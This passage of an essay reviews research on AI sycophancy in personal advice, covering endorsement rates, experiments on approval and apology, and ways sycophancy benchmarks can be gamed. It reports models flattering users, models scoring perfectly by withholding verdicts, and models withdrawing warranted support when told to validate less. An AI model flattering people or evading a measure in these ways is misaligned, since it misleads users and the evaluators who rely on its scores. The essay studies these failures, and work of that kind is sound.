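- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, which the models endorsed 47% of the time.

The paper's headline result is that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, since it is close to the average of the three results and a ratio can't be calculated where the human rate is zero. The rates for the general requests and the harmful acts also exclude replies that took no clear side. The typical model took a side on only about 885 of the 3,027 general requests, and when it did, it usually approved of the user's action.

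Comparing AI with strangers on the internet may also be unfair. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University points out that people flatter each other too, and that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk face to face. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, often all at once. They compared AI with people who had no stake in the conflict because users often expect AI to be neutral. The woman's best friend might well have told her she did nothing wrong, but she would have known to expect that from a friend.

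Newer models may flatter less. Anthropic used an AI classifier to look for signs of sycophancy, such as unwillingness to push back, in Claude conversations from March and April 2026. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. These rates aren't comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues, who counted endorsements, including deserved ones.

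One way to test an AI's advice without a human baseline is to tell it the same story from both sides. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 Reddit posts in which readers had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. In one post, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say that. The models could answer only that the writer was or wasn't in the wrong. GPT-4o cleared both mother and daughter, while Gemini cleared only the daughter.

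On average, the models cleared both sides in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Clearing both sides isn't always flattery. If the mother's version leaves out or softens what makes her look bad, an advisor judging only that version could reasonably clear her too. The better response to a one-sided account is to say that it is one-sided, but the models couldn't do this when they had to choose between two verdicts. In real conversations, they often don't do it either. Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only the user's account.

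### What approval does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit in which readers had found the writer at fault, then read an AI's reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people recalled a real conflict and exchanged eight rounds of messages about it with an approving or disapproving AI. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings on seven-point scales were with the approving AI.

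| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

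Neither the tone of the reply nor its label significantly affected these two ratings. The result for tone is useful to designers because it suggests that an AI can be warm without making people surer that they were right. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, researchers at MIT similarly distinguish flattery in how an AI speaks from flattery in what it tells the user.

The experiments had no neutral AI, so they can't show whether approval made people more stubborn or disapproval made them more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI, which presented several points of view without taking a side. In one of its studies, 1,099 people discussed a conflict. Those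 who talked to a flattering AI blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were just as able to take that person's perspective.

The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that much of the effect came from the disapproving AI making people reconsider. If so, an advisor that merely avoids flattery may help the woman little more than one that flatters her. To help her more, it would have to raise her sister's side of the quarrel.

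It is also unclear whether people should have been more willing to make amends. Apologising was arguably right in the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had found the person at fault. In the live conversations, the researchers had only the participant's own account. An AI that persuaded someone to apologise to an abusive partner would have scored well on willingness to make amends.

### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

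People rated the approving AI's replies 9% to 15% higher for quality than the disapproving AI's, and said they were 13% more likely to return to the approving AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar preference when people could compare AIs. They had 500 people discuss a situation of their own with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, without telling them which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

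A November 2026 experiment by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, seems to show the opposite. It distinguished an advisor's agreement with a person's decision from agreement with their reasons for it. The researchers gave 121 people a standard questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation. If someone's answers put caring for others above achievement, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision their values favoured.

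Each participant saw replies from three AI advisors side by side. For this person, they would be:

| Advisor matches | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about your friend | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home | You care for the friendship better if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

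Participants said which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision of their own. The most popular advisor appealed to their values but argued for the opposite decision. It led the advisor that matched both their values and their decision by 8 points, and the one that matched only their decision by 10. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to show them an alternative, as long as it appeals to something they care about.

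Even so, 60% of the choices went to the two advisors who recommended the favoured decision, so most people did not choose to hear disagreement. Those choices were split between two advisors, while everyone who wanted to hear the other side had to pick the third.

The experiment also can't show how much matching reasons matter when the advisor disagrees, because no advisor recommended the opposite decision for reasons the person cared less about. When two advisors both recommended the favoured decision, matching reasons made no detectable difference (31% against 29%).

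The researchers also inferred the "favoured" decision from the questionnaire, and that inference can be wrong. Someone who values friendship above achievement may still stay home if she could lose her job over the presentation. The advisor classified as disagreeing with her would then be agreeing with her. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers did not measure whether any of the advisors led to better decisions.

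The preference faded when participants considered the same advisors for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job applicants, without seeing what the advisors would recommend, and no advisor was a clear favourite. Participants could also refuse all three. They did so 12% of the time when asked about consulting an advisor, 27% when asked about letting one draft a message and 38% when asked about letting one act on their behalf. The consulting and acting questions used the same six tasks, so the increase from 12% to 38% reflects the advisor's role, but the drafting questions used different tasks. People whose answers showed a stronger preference for one value over another were more likely to refuse help with consulting and drafting, so people may refuse even an advisor tailored to their values.

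### Two findings about what users prefer

The results are easier to reconcile when the kinds of opposition are compared.

| | What people judged | What the opposing AI did | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A real or imagined conflict | Disapproved of what they had done | Higher ratings for the approving AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A situation of their own | Questioned their views and gave counterarguments | 54.6% chose the flattering AI |
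| Park and colleagues | Eight written dilemmas | Recommended another option, for reasons they valued | 40% chose the opposing AI, 60% one of the other two |

People may accept "here is another way to be a good friend" more easily than "you treated your friend badly" because the first concerns a future decision and assumes good intentions, while the second is a criticism. It may also matter that the dilemmas in the last experiment didn't belong to anyone in particular. Being able to compare the advisors doesn't explain the difference, because participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues could also compare them. No experiment has varied these features separately, so these explanations remain guesses.

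Users' ratings can't show which advisor is better in either case, because people may rate advice highly for reasons other than its quality. People who chose the flattering AI tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called the approving AI "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view.

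Choosing the advisor with the lowest ratings would be no better, because people also dislike advice that is rude, confused or wrong. Even the popularity of the opposing advisor in the experiment by Park and colleagues shows only that people liked its replies, which might have talked them out of a good decision.

People's ratings of advice may not show whether it influenced them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people make a real donation decision after talking to an AI, talking to another person or receiving no advice. People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, even though they also rated it as more sycophantic. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. But in another study, cited by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) in *Tailored to you*, people said they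 had followed an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

### Advice about one's own tastes

An advisor who thinks differently is valuable for factual questions, where advisor and asker are looking for the same answer. When the question is what someone will enjoy, the right answer differs from person to person, so an advisor with different tastes may be describing what the advisor would enjoy instead.

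Meng, Chen and Bartels (2015), in *Reasoning About Diverse Evidence in Preference Predictions*, tested how people treat such advisors. They offered 201 people the opinions of 12 film reviewers, ranked by how closely each reviewer's tastes matched the participant's, and let them consult three about an unfamiliar film. When predicting how much they would like the film themselves, 51% picked the three most similar reviewers. Only 27% did so when predicting what the average person would think, and 25% when predicting box-office takings.

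In a second experiment, 398 people first learned that the reviewer most similar to them had given the film 9 out of 10. They made a prediction and then saw that another reviewer had given it 8.5. When the second reviewer was the least similar of the 12, they lowered their prediction of their own enjoyment by 1.8 points on a ten-point scale, although both reviewers had praised the film. They did not lower their predictions of what the average person would think or how much the film would earn.

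It can be sensible to count a reviewer's praise against a film if that reviewer usually disagrees with you. In a pilot study, the researchers described one reviewer as agreeing with the participant 80% of the time and another as agreeing 20% of the time. Suppose you like half of all films, and both reviewers liked this one. The first reviewer's praise raises the odds that you will like it to 4:1. If the two reviewers' opinions are independent once your own opinion of the film is taken into account, the second reviewer's praise multiplies those odds by 0.2/0.8, which brings them back to even. But if people with opposite tastes both like a film because it is exceptionally good, the second reviewer's praise should count in its favour. In the pilot, 61% of people said that it would.

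A dissimilar advisor can still help by supplying facts. If someone with opposite tastes loved a film, that may put you off it, but it is still useful to hear from them that it is three hours long and has no dialogue. Likewise, an advisor that puts independence above family will probably reach conclusions the woman rejects, but it may notice that she has never told her sister how tired she is. Evaluators should therefore look at what an advisor notices as well as what it recommends.

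### Substitute measures and how to game them

Telling the AI the same story from each person's side, as *ELEPHANT* does, is the easiest available test to automate. But its score counts only the pairs in which the AI finds neither person at fault, so several kinds of bad advisor can get a perfect score.

| Advisor | Tells the wronged person | Tells the person at fault | Share of pairs counted as sycophantic |
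|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Not wrong | Not wrong | 100% |
| Harsh | Wrong | Wrong | 0% |
| Backwards | Wrong | Not wrong | 0% |
| Evasive | No verdict | No verdict | 0% |
| Fair | Not wrong | Wrong | 0% |

One practical problem is that models can avoid giving a verdict. Two versions of Llama that the researchers had trained to be less sycophantic scored a perfect 0%, but they gave no verdict on most of the posts. When told to be less validating, models stopped offering support even where people would have thought it appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" to the instruction made them follow it either almost everywhere or almost nowhere.

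Evaluators could catch the harsh and evasive advisors by reporting all the combinations of verdicts, including refusals. They need somebody's view of who was at fault to catch the backwards one. Even a fair score shows only that the advisor is consistent with that view. An advisor that always sided with parents against children would also be consistent in any story that pits a parent against a child.

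Another measure is whether the advice raises something that the person later accepts as relevant. The woman could list what matters to her before she consults the AI. A few days later, she would mark which of the AI's additional points mattered, even if she disagreed with its conclusion. An objection would then count if it improved her thinking but didn't change her mind.

An advisor could game this by listing 30 obvious points, such as her finances and her health, hoping she accepts some. If evaluators scored the proportion accepted instead, the advisor could mention only one point that nobody would reject. Evaluators could limit the number of points and mix in others taken from advice to people with similar problems. If she accepts six of the AI's ten points but also five of ten borrowed ones, the AI has added little that was specific to her.

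A persuasive advisor could still convince her that something trivial matters. People do give some weight to the reasons behind advice, since Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. But someone can give a good argument for a minor point, so the borrowed points should come with arguments of similar quality.

Evaluators could also ask people weeks later whether they still endorse their decision. By then the comfort of being told they were right may have worn off, and they will know more about what happened. But people tend to defend choices they can't undo, and they see the results only of the option they chose. If the AI advises the woman to stop speaking to her sister, she could sincerely endorse the decision weeks later because she never learned that her sister was about to apologise.

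Randomly assigning people to different advisors would help, because evaluators could then compare how many in each group regretted their decisions. But that comparison would be unreliable if an advisor had changed the standards by which people judge themselves. An advisor could also reduce regret by always recommending the cautious option, or by being so vague that nobody could blame it.

People don't necessarily see through flattery over time. In the main study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people discussed personal problems with an AI 12 times over three weeks. Those with the flattering AI consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt increasingly understood. They also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Participants rated the conversations and not the decisions that followed, so the study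 doesn't rule out later regret, but there was no sign that the appeal of flattery wears off on its own.

The remaining option is to have outsiders judge the advice without knowing which advisor wrote it or what the person did afterwards. They have no relationship to protect or past choice to defend. But if they read only the woman's account, they will be as poorly informed as the AI, so they should also hear from her sister if possible.

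Outside judges also bring their own values. An AI trained to predict what a typical panel approves of would give everyone conventional advice, including people with good reasons to live differently. If the AI had learned from Reddit verdicts and the judges came from Reddit, their agreement would be weak evidence that the advice was good, because they could share the same errors. Evaluators could choose some judges who share the user's values and some who don't, and report the two groups separately. They could also ask the judges whether the advice left out anything important. People with different values may agree on that more often than on what the user should do.

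Using several of these measures together makes them harder to game. A harsh advisor does well when each side tells its version of the story, but few people would accept its points as relevant. An advisor that lists obvious considerations may please the person it advises but fail to impress outsiders who have read both accounts.

### When to object without being asked

People often ask a narrower question than the one that matters. The woman might ask only for help writing a message telling her sister she won't be coming at Christmas. The AI then has to decide whether to mention the quarrel at all.

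Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft guidance for this situation. Its author describes it as a very tentative note after a couple of days' work, so it is considered opinion, not evidence about what works. The draft recommends that an AI raise a missing consideration more readily when the stakes are high and the user is likely to be receptive. One test is whether a person of integrity would feel obliged to mention the point. The test for questioning how the user has framed the decision is whether the user would thank the AI, "either now or in hindsight".

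The AI should also be open about what it is doing. In one of the draft's examples, a senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritise. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. The AI recommends bills that meet those criteria, then says it will "flag separately" that a pandemic preparedness bill could matter enormously, though it offers little political benefit. It doesn't pretend that this bill fits what the aide asked for, and it offers to return to the main question.

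Forethought also gives reasons not to do this often. Unrequested objections can seem preachy or suggest that the AI has an agenda, and a user who came for help with a message may not want to defend her life choices first. Training an AI to raise concerns about important decisions could also make it less helpful with ordinary ones. And if the AI questions every message the woman writes, she will probably start ignoring its warnings, including any she needs.

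The draft takes into account how receptive the user is, but someone who is certain that she did nothing wrong is the least likely to welcome an objection and may need it most. An AI that holds back whenever it expects to annoy her would give her much the same experience as one that flatters her. The hindsight test is better in principle, but the AI has to guess what she will think later and will usually never find out whether it was right.

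An AI would reduce this problem by giving more weight to the stakes than to the user's mood. If the message to her sister is about being late for lunch, the AI should just write it. If the message would end the relationship, the AI could draft it, mention once that she had described her sister as the person she relied on most, and ask whether she wants to wait a day before sending it. This draws on something she has said she values and leaves the decision with her.
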